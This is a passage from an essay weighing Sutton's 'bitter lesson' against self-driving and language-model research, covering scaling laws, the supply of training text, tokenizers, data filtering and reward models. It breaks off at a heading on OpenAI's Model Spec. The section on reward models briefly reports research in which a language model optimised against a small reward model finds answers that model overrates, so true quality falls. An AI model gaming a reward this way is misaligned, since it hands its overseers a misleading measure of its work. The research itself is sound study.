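Driving has more data, so the dispute there is further along. The traditional design has separate modules for detecting objects, locating the car, predicting what others will do, planning a path and controlling the wheels. Chang says that engineers can inspect and debug each module, but that an error in one passes to the next and the design copes poorly with unusual situations. An end-to-end network learns to turn camera images into a path or steering commands. Chang says that end-to-end systems, including Tesla's and Wayve's, can beat modular ones on certain benchmarks, but gives no figures.

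The benchmark evidence has changed quickly. In 2023 a planner made mostly of hand-written rules won a competition based on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a planner for 1.6 billion kilometres in an engineered simulator, without any examples of human driving. It outperformed the best specialised planners on nuPlan and two other benchmarks. This looks like AlphaZero's success in a new field, except that the simulator gave the planner the exact position of every other car, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

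Waymo has the best-documented results on public roads. It built its service on separate modules, detailed maps and several kinds of sensor. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) studied 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Tesla, which had moved to a mostly end-to-end network, opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in each car. The comparison favours Waymo, but it doesn't show how much the modules helped, because Waymo also had more sensors and many more years of driverless testing.

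Waymo itself has moved towards learning. In a 2025 study using nearly 500,000 hours of driving data, its researchers reported that the error of their models for predicting and planning movement fell steadily as computation grew. In December 2025 the company described a system that is trained end to end but still produces an explicit list of objects and a description of the road as intermediate results. These restrict the network less than the old modules did, and they let engineers check a planned path against the road and the other vehicles before the car follows it.

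## Is human-written text raw data or human knowledge?

A self-driving car's network learns from sensor recordings, whereas a language model learns mostly from text people chose to write. Its developers collect trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

At every position in the text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss there is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the loss on "Paris" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. An average loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² ≈ 7 equally likely tokens each time.

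A language model learns grammar without anyone writing the rules for it. It learns that one dog barks and two dogs bark because getting the verb right lowers the loss. The same procedure works on Japanese or computer code, so pre-training seems to pass both the discovery test and the transfer test. But when a model learns that ethanol boils at 78°C, it learns this from people who measured it. The procedure also transfers only to subjects and languages with enough human writing. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

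Pre-training passes the override test in that enough contrary text can outweigh a mistake, but someone has to write that text. If every author repeats the same myth, the model minimizes its loss by repeating it too.

A labelled dataset has much the same strengths and weaknesses as human-written text. The main difference is that radiologists have to label X-rays specially for the program, while people wrote most web pages for each other. This makes text look like data that already existed and only had to be collected, as photographs and sound recordings did.

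### Sutton's verdicts and Rogers's loophole

In 2025, Sutton told Patel that language models are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He noted that they do better the more human knowledge goes into them, "so it feels good". This is the second observation in his essay, that building in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually, which would be another case of the bitter lesson, with a method built on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

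He was more definite in his 2026 conversation with Sequoia Capital, where he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They are a positive example because they let developers use enormous amounts of computation by "drink[ing] in the internet". They become a negative one when the finite internet starts to limit them. Unlike the first claim, the second is a forecast, and Sutton hedged it by saying only that it "could be" a case of relying too much on human knowledge.

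Anna Rogers, a language-processing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks Sutton's essay does not address the knowledge contained in human-written text. The essay criticises researchers who use "their human knowledge of the domain". The people who wrote the web were mostly not AI researchers, so a developer can follow the essay fully and still depend on human knowledge for everything the model learns. Rogers calls this a "giant loophole" and concludes that scaling has made the dependence on handcrafted knowledge worse.

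Rogers blames the analogy with chess and Go. A game program can generate as much data as it likes, choose which positions to learn from, and rely on every result being correct. Text has to be written by somebody, so developers must use what exists, and its quality depends on why the author was writing. Rogers argues that researchers used to write hundreds of patterns by hand and now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

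This works well for common patterns. By Zipf's law, a rule of thumb, the most common word in a language appears about 10,000 times as often as the word ranked 10,000th, so almost any large sample will cover the common cases. Many rare cases will be missing, though, and nobody has a list of the missing ones. Rogers thinks language will always need new human contributions, because people keep changing what there is to know. She would like developers to trace which texts a model's abilities came from, so that they can reward their writers.

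Rogers is right that the knowledge came from people, but calling it "handcrafted" is a stretch. Cyc's staff wrote their 30 million assertions for Cyc, in a form its program could use directly. Someone who posts advice about a broken dishwasher hasn't decided what a language model should learn from it, and the model might pick up some plumbing, some grammar or the tone of an annoyed customer. Text also avoids Sutton's one technical objection to built-in knowledge, that it complicates the method, because adding another billion web pages doesn't make the training procedure any more complex. Like older kinds of built-in knowledge, though, text might eventually stop producing improvements.

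### What happens when developers leave some text out

Developers can test how much an ability depends on particular text by training a model without it. Suppose a company leaves material on cyberattacks out of training to make its model harder to misuse, and the model then scores 80 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.

The failure rate has doubled, from 10 to 20 percent, so the missing text was useful. But the model has kept most of its ability. This could be because much of hacking is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, which the company would have left in. The filter may also have missed some attack material, or the model may have learned some of the skill by trial and error in later training. The two scores don't show how much each of these mattered. They are also weak evidence of how a model would do without human text, since this one would still have trained on nearly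 everything else people have written about computers.

Removing facts from training data may have a larger effect than removing instructions for a skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did little better than guessing on questions about those threats, while their general abilities hardly changed. A model can work out a new attack on a program from what it has learned about programs in general, but it needs information about a particular virus to predict how that virus behaves.

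### A model of the world or of its authors?

Many AI researchers see a text corpus as data about the world that people have written down. It contains weather records, laboratory results, and computer programs followed by their output. Knowing some chemistry helps predict the next number in a table of chemical measurements. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation. On this view, a person who writes down a temperature has much the same role as a person who points a camera.

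Patel suggested to Sutton that a language model would have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed. He said that people have a model of the world, but a language model only imitates people, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also argued that this kind of training has no "ground truth", because nothing defines the right thing to say. By contrast, a reinforcement-learning program can test whether a move is good by playing it and seeing whether it brings reward.

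Two small experiments are relevant to this dispute. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a Transformer on written lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network received no board or rules, but nearly every move it predicted was legal. The researchers then trained a second, simple network on the first one's internal activity, and it identified whether each square was empty, black or white with about 98 percent accuracy. When they altered the activity to change the colour of a piece, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

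A program generated most of these games by choosing random legal moves. The network had no player with a model of the board to imitate, so it must have inferred the board from the sequences. This is a good answer to the claim that predicting tokens can only produce a model of people.

The other experiment shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always suggested legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by those turns, it contained nonexistent streets and impossible flyovers. The networks also performed badly when forced to take detours. Networks trained on random routes had a more accurate map than those trained on efficient ones. That supports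 part of Sutton's case, because the routes of sensible drivers, like much of what people write, record what works and rarely show what would have happened otherwise.

Sutton also objects that a system makes a real prediction only if it revises that prediction when something unexpected happens, which neither experiment tests. A language model's weights don't change while people use it. Patel replied that models do adapt within a conversation, for example by abandoning an approach to a mathematics problem when it fails. A model may therefore know a lot about the world and still lack what Sutton means by a world model. Whether it can keep learning is a separate question from where its first knowledge came from.

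### Do children learn by imitation?

In the same interview, Patel said that children learn by copying the people around them, at first without understanding the words they repeat. Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said that when he looks at infants, he sees them waving their hands and moving their eyes with no example to copy. He added that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation.

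The evidence on very young infants mostly favours Sutton. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out their tongue. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 106 infants and 11 gestures, at four ages from one to nine weeks. The babies stuck out their tongues just as often when the adult did something else.

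Infants also learn a lot by trying things. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues found that toddlers averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. Speech also begins partly this way. In *Social Interaction Shapes Babbling* (2003), Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West asked some mothers to smile at and touch their eight-month-olds whenever the babies made a sound. These babies soon made more speech-like sounds than babies whose mothers responded at other times. The smiles and touches contained no speech sounds to copy, so they worked more like a reward.

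By about one year, though, children clearly imitate. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Later, 69 percent of the infants used their own foreheads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21 percent did if she had been holding a blanket, and the rest used their hands. The infants seem to have judged whether the odd method had a purpose. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) found that three- and four-year-olds copied even the pointless steps in opening a puzzle box, while young chimpanzees skipped those steps when the box was transparent.

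Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people in the Arctic could never have reasoned out how to hunt and prepare a seal, and that each generation had to copy its elders and make small changes. Sutton accepted this but called it "a small thing" on top of trial and error. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Someone who wants a machine that can do science has more reason to care about the abilities that people have and squirrels don't.

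Sutton is still right on a narrower point. The infant who watches someone press a lamp sees the result but must find the commands for their own neck muscles by trying, whereas the text in pre-training gives the correct output at every step. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees with Sutton and says that animals are never "teleoperated" in this way, except in rare cases such as when a parent moves a child's hand to guide a spoon. The difference matters less for language than for walking, because a child who hears a sentence has heard the words to produce, though they must still work out how to pronounce them.

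### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees with much of Sutton's criticism. He points out that people wrote the text for pre-training, prepared the examples for later training and tuned the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. He calls language models "ghosts", imperfect copies distilled from humanity's documents, and contrasts them with the animal-like learner that Sutton wants to build.

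But Karpathy doubts that anyone knows how to build the alternative. AlphaZero learned Go from nothing, but Go is a simple, closed world. Animals aren't a good precedent either, because they don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour because evolution gave it a brain that was nearly ready at birth. It couldn't do that if it had to begin with random movements, as a reinforcement-learning program does.

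Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution" because developers can't rerun evolution but can train on text from the internet. Pre-training gives billions of parameters a useful starting point before the model learns from rewards. Karpathy still thinks the bitter lesson is correct as an ideal to pursue and perhaps never reach. He says language models may follow it "practically", at least compared with what came before, but not "platonically".

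In his interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel objected that evolution must mostly have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge during life, while pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take up less than a gigabyte, so it can't list the strengths of the brain's trillions of connections. If Patel is right, evolution is closer to what Sutton recommends than to what language-model developers do.

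Karpathy accepted that the genome must contain learning algorithms. He replied that during pre-training a model memorises facts but also picks up general procedures, such as learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt. He told Patel that the memorised facts may even be a hindrance, because models rely on them too much and struggle with anything unlike the internet. He would like researchers to remove most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters.

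Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees with both of them. He argues that evolution provides a lot of specific knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. He also expects the idea of a cognitive core to fail, because a person who was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb".

A working cognitive core would be strong evidence that human text is a temporary aid. Developers could use what people wrote to teach a model how to think, then discard most of the content, so the limits of that content would matter less. If Mowshowitz is right that thinking and knowing can't be separated, a model's abilities will remain tied to the specific things people have written.

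### The error that more computation leaves

Sutton's forecast depends on what happens when computation keeps growing and text doesn't. A scaling law gives a first answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

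Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because even a perfect predictor can't always know whether a writer's next word will be "big" or "large".

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. The new ones were:

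L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and spends all additional computation on larger models. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. The corrected formula then gives:

| Parameters N | Operations | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
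|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5.9 × 10²² | 0.182 | 0.075 | 2.074 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

A hand-built system with a false assumption produces the same kind of curve. Here, more computation helps less and less, and the loss never falls below 1.892. More text can lower this floor, whereas no amount of data can correct a false assumption that the design enforces. But halving the 0.075 takes about 6.7 times as many tokens.

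The formula also suggests that the quantity of text isn't the most important limit. With 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of the usable supply, the text term falls to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining loss is E. A model that reached E would predict human writing as well as possible, which would take great knowledge. But if a proof contains a mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake and would raise it by correcting the proof. Even with unlimited text, pre-training would still teach models to predict what people write, and that is closer to Sutton's complaint than the size of the internet is.

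These small numbers should be treated with some caution, because the correction moved E from 1.69 to 1.82, a change larger than the whole text term in the table. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to more computation. The formula's practical advice, to increase model size and text in about equal proportion, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms this advice, which for Chinchilla meant about 20 tokens per parameter. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, since reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores while its pre-training loss stays nearly the same.

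### What larger models do with too little text

The table assumes that a larger model never does worse. But when text is scarce, developers train on it several times, and a large model can start to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The formula has no term for this. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) points out that it also doesn't distinguish between training on a trillion different tokens and training on the same billion a thousand times.

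In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied the problem by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With standard training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, up to 30 times stronger than usual. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

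Training many separate models and averaging their predictions worked better still. Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.27, and that the best combination of larger models and more of them would match standard training on 5.17 times as much text. Computation can therefore replace some human writing, if researchers find good ways to use it. But each method levelled off, and the estimate of 5.17 comes from a tiny corpus. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more text.

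Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found another fault in the formula. It implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In their experiments, the increase was greater for larger models, which are the ones that can use the most computation. They also found that training on copies of the text with random words hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

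### How much text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated in 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate of the supply of human-written text. Google's index contained roughly 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation gives 510 trillion (range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). The whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, might contain 3,100 trillion.

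Much of this text is spam or near-duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it, and that training on the same text repeatedly can have the effect of up to five times as much text. For example, using a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling the effect by repetition gives about 300 trillion, which is also their central estimate. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected training datasets to reach the size of this usable stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, because datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year while the stock grew by at most 10 percent.

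The date depends on developers continuing to make pre-training runs larger, which has become less certain. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would need about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more text than this ratio suggests because smaller models are cheaper to run, but even at 200 tokens per parameter, the run would need only about 58 trillion. For a run of this size, good text on a particular subject may run short well before text in general does.

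Repeating text works well at first. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that four passes through a dataset were almost as good as four times as much new text. They described the value of repetition with the formula

effective text = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the amount of different text, R is the number of extra passes and R* is about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and 40 passes are worth 15.2 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

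Even that is too optimistic for large models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repetition eventually does harm, and sooner when the model is large for the amount of text. With 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget, they followed Muennighoff and colleagues' formula and trained a model of 950 million parameters for seven passes. It ended up as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19.3 equally likely tokens. Following their own formula, they trained a model of 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, which lowered the number to 17.7. Stronger weight decay reduced the harm from repetition by about 70 percent.

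New pages are also less likely to contain new human knowledge. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release appeared to be at least partly AI-written. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose rare cases and become more average, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. Their experiments mostly replaced human text with generated text, which is harsher than adding generated pages to an archive that developers already have. Developers who want new human writing still have to find it among the generated pages.

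Developers also generate synthetic text on purpose. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "just a big mistake", because a small program can only produce a small world. His colleague Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. For example, someone training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first have to hire experts who know what those echoes should sound like. Sonya Huang suggested that developers could use the loss curve to choose the data, but Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers went on holiday.

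Rogers argues in her slides for the 2026 ICLR conference that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary or a question and answer, but can't supply new facts. This is convincing for facts about people, since no model can work out from old text what a slang word will mean next year. The claim is too strong for mathematics and programming, where a model can write a proof that no person has written and a computer can check it.

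## Which parts of a language model are still made by hand?

The developers of a language model decide how to split text into tokens, which pages to train on, what counts as a good answer, and what instructions to give the finished model. If Sutton is right, learned methods should take over these decisions as computation grows, except where a decision is only about what people want.

### Tokenizers

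A separate program, the tokenizer, prepares text for a language model by cutting it into tokens from a fixed list and replacing each token with a number. Most developers build the list by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes (one for each English letter), finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats until the list is full. The Llama 3 tokenizer has 128,000 tokens, and each token covers 4.57 bytes of English on average, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026).

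The tokens come from counting, so nobody has to choose them one by one. But people choose the counting procedure, the length of the token list and some extra rules, such as how to treat spaces and digits. Nothing the model learns later can change the list, so a tokenizer fails the override test.

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Hello Wor!", which a typical tokenizer splits into "Hello", "Wor" and "!". In "Hello World!", the middle token is "World" instead. The model receives two unrelated numbers for "Wor" and "World", so it has to learn indirectly that they share three letters.

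Tokenization causes more trouble with numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 34567 becomes 345 and 67. Both numbers end in the same five digits but share no tokens, which is awkward for a model that has to add them. *Tokenization counts* (Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 added long numbers correctly about 76 percent of the time with this grouping, and about 98 percent when commas forced the groups to start from the right. The difference was smaller in larger models, which apparently learn to work around the tokenizer.

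The purest alternative is to give the model raw bytes. This makes the text about four times as long for the model, so processing it takes more computation. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared byte and token models in bits per byte, which is the model's loss divided by the length of the text and allows a fair comparison between tokenizers. A byte model needed 7.9 times as much computation as a token model to reach a loss of 1.0, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. Lee and colleagues predict that the two will perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a tiny fraction of what leading developers now use.

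That prediction holds only for models that write from left to right. Some newer models fill in hidden pieces of text in any order, and their predicted budget was over 10²⁶ operations. A left-to-right model can guess most of a word from its first few letters, whereas the newer models see words broken up by random gaps.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Byte Language Models* that token models outperformed byte models at every computing budget they tried, even though the byte models had some help, including learned representations of common short strings. The byte models did better only when the two kinds had the same number of parameters, which gives the byte model more computation for each sentence. Most of that advantage disappeared when they ran the text through a token model's layers four times.

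Limisiewicz and colleagues trained over 1,300 models to find the best token length. The table gives the lowest loss, in bits per byte, for three kinds of token. For the middle column, they disabled 90 percent of the Llama 3 vocabulary, which shortened the average token to 3.71 bytes.

| Training operations | Single characters | A tenth of the vocabulary | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 |
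| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| 10²¹ | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 |

The full vocabulary starts with a clear lead but has narrowly lost it by the last row. Single characters are still behind, but the gap has shrunk by almost three-quarters. This looks like the early advantage that Sutton expects from hand-crafted knowledge.

It is unclear how far the trend will go. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a formula in which the best token length is T₀/C^δ bytes, where C is the number of operations. With their constants for ordinary tokenizers (T₀ = 1577, δ = 0.129), the best length falls to one byte at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. With their constants for models that group bytes internally (T₀ = 18.2, δ = 0.035), it falls to one byte at about 10³⁶ operations, which is unlikely ever to be practical.

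### Models that learn to group bytes

Grouping bytes saves computation, so a better replacement for the tokenizer may be a model that learns its own groups. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) built one at Meta, described in *Byte Latent Transformer*. A small byte model estimates how uncertain each next byte is. A new group begins wherever the uncertainty passes a threshold, and the large model runs once per group, so it runs more often where the text is hard to predict. For example, after the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy after the M.

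The Byte Latent Transformer averaged 61.1 percent on seven tests, against 60.0 for a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer, when both had 8 billion parameters and equal training computation. It was far better at spelling, with 99.9 percent against 1.1, but worse at deleting a given word from a sentence. Pagnoni and colleagues also compared models that needed the same computation to run once trained. The token models did better after a little training, but byte models with longer groups of bytes overtook them at about three times the amount of text usually considered efficient for a model of that size.

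People still made some of the decisions about grouping. The small model trains separately, so the large one can't correct the boundaries the small one sets, and people choose the threshold. For the comparison on seven tests, they lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training because this improved the scores.

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns the boundaries together with everything else. Its designers call tokenization "handcrafted" and cite the bitter lesson as a reason to replace it. The network turns each byte into a list of numbers that also reflects the bytes before it, and compares neighbouring lists with the formula

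p = ½ · (1 − cos θ)

where cos θ is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite ones. A new group begins when p is at least 0.5. If cos θ is 0.8, p is 0.1 and the group continues; if cos θ is −0.2, p is 0.6 and a new one starts. Training adjusts how the network computes the lists, and so moves the boundaries. People set only a target for the average length of a group.

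H-Net can also combine its groups into larger ones. With two levels of grouping, it averaged 58.2 percent on seven tests, while a token-based Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 55.5 percent using the same data and computation. H-Net had overtaken the Transformer after 30 billion bytes of training.

As a control, Hwang and colleagues also trained a version that starts a new group at every space, a simple rule written by hand. It scored 57.1, slightly more than the 56.2 of an H-Net with one learned level, which had put most of its boundaries at spaces. For English, then, much of the gain came from the rest of the design and from the second level. Learning the boundaries matters more where no such rule exists, as in Chinese, which is written without spaces. On a Chinese reasoning test, H-Net scored 66.3, against 59.9 for the model with tokens.

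The 2026 paper *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking* criticises some of H-Net's boundaries as less meaningful. In its example, H-Net cuts "checking" after "ch" and splits "model" across three groups, while a modified version keeps both words whole. But this judges boundaries by what people find meaningful, which Sutton's essay warns against, and other boundaries may work better for the network.

Developers have been slow to switch from tokenizers to byte models. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied exclusively on tokenizers, and Lee and colleagues still called this the standard recipe in May 2026. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of how researchers compare the two approaches. Researchers usually train a byte model and a token model from scratch, but the leading token models also benefit from constant improvements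 in data and training, which would be very expensive for a byte project to match.

Researchers converted Olmo 3, a finished open model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte model called Bolmo, using less than 1 percent of a typical pre-training budget. Bolmo did much better than the original on tasks about individual characters and performed similarly on most others. If conversion takes so little training, tokenizers probably survive more because of habit and existing software than because the knowledge built into them is still useful.

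### Choosing the data

Raw web pages contain a lot of spam, menus and repeated text, so developers filter them. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face tested how much filtering matters. They had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. They then ran the classifier on 15 trillion tokens of text that had already passed simpler filters, and kept only the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

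Penedo and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter design on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Training on the educational pages raised the score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, from 33 to 37 percent, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Both training runs used the same amount of computation, so the gains came entirely from the choice of pages.

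People did very little of the reading in this experiment. They wrote a short prompt that told the Llama model to look for material suitable for teaching in primary and secondary school. The filter then raised scores on tests made of school questions. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the filtered pages are better for everything.

Rogers considers this kind of selection a new form of hand-crafting. She objects to "data ablations", in which developers try different training sets and keep the one that does best on benchmarks they picked beforehand. Her example of where this can lead is FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had privileged access to the problems when it reported its results, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed this. Rogers argues that even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, it would be deliberately putting human-defined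 patterns into the model if it used them to find or create similar material.

Choosing training data is hand-crafted in Sutton's sense when developers rely on their knowledge of the domain, as when they decide that a model needs more geometry. A program that tries a thousand data mixtures and keeps the best is searching, which Sutton recommends, though people still choose the test that defines "best".

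Programs can do well at setting the proportions of a model's training data. The creators of the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, computer code and medical papers, set its proportions by judgement. *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) used a model with 280 million parameters to set them instead. The method gave more weight to any source on which this small model did much worse than a reference model, because the gap suggested that there was more left to learn. An 8-billion-parameter model was then trained with the new proportions. On tests that the method had no information about, it scored 6.5 points higher on average than a model trained with the original proportions, and it needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match that model.

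People may not be good judges of training text. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), Jeffrey Li and colleagues asked researchers to rate web pages, then compared the ratings with the results of several automatic filters. The best models weren't trained on text chosen by the filters that agreed most with the researchers.

The best filter also changes with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Sachin Goyal, Pratyush Maini and colleagues studied models that match pictures with captions. When compute was limited, training on only the highest-rated pairs worked best. With more compute, the model went through those pairs so often that it learned little more from them, and a bigger, lower-rated set worked better. A developer who settled on a strict filter after small experiments would therefore be making the mistake Sutton describes, but could easily correct it by loosening the filter, which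 doesn't require a new design.

### What counts as a good answer?

A model fresh from pre-training continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. The usual remedy begins with people, who read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference between two answers' scores is converted into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that Smith's chess program used to turn material into a chance of winning. If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a person will choose the first is 73 percent. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

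Preference labels can substitute for a lot of computation. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people to write and compare answers. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. GPT-3 stored more knowledge but had not been trained on what people wanted from it.

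Like labels on photographs, preference labels mix goals with knowledge. A labeler who picks the shorter of two correct answers is expressing a goal, while one who picks the answer with the right dose of a medicine is supplying a fact. If the labeler is wrong about the dose, they teach the model an error. One way to tell goals from knowledge is to ask whether two people who knew all the facts could still reasonably disagree, as they could about length but not about the dose.

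A reward model's errors become more serious as a language model is optimised further against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model against one of the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose for a while and then fell, because the language model found answers that the small model overrated. Past that point, more computation made the answers worse, whereas a false assumption in a hand-built system only stops progress at some level.

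Models can replace many of the human judges. In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google had a language model choose between summaries. People preferred the system trained on the model's choices to the starting model 71 percent of the time, and preferred the system trained on human choices to the starting model 73 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already replaced human labels about harmful answers with a list of written principles, which a model applied to its own drafts. People then state the goal only once, in a few sentences, and the model judges which answers meet it, using what it has learned from text.

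Grading rubrics reintroduce some human knowledge. A rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain, and a model checks the answer against the list. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some of these express preferences, such as using plain language. Many contain medical knowledge, such as when a symptom calls for an ambulance, which a good enough model could in principle learn elsewhere. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics for training. This worked better when the model had an expert's reference answer to work from, so the experts still supplied useful knowledge that the model lacked.

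### From rules to judgment in OpenAI's Model Spec

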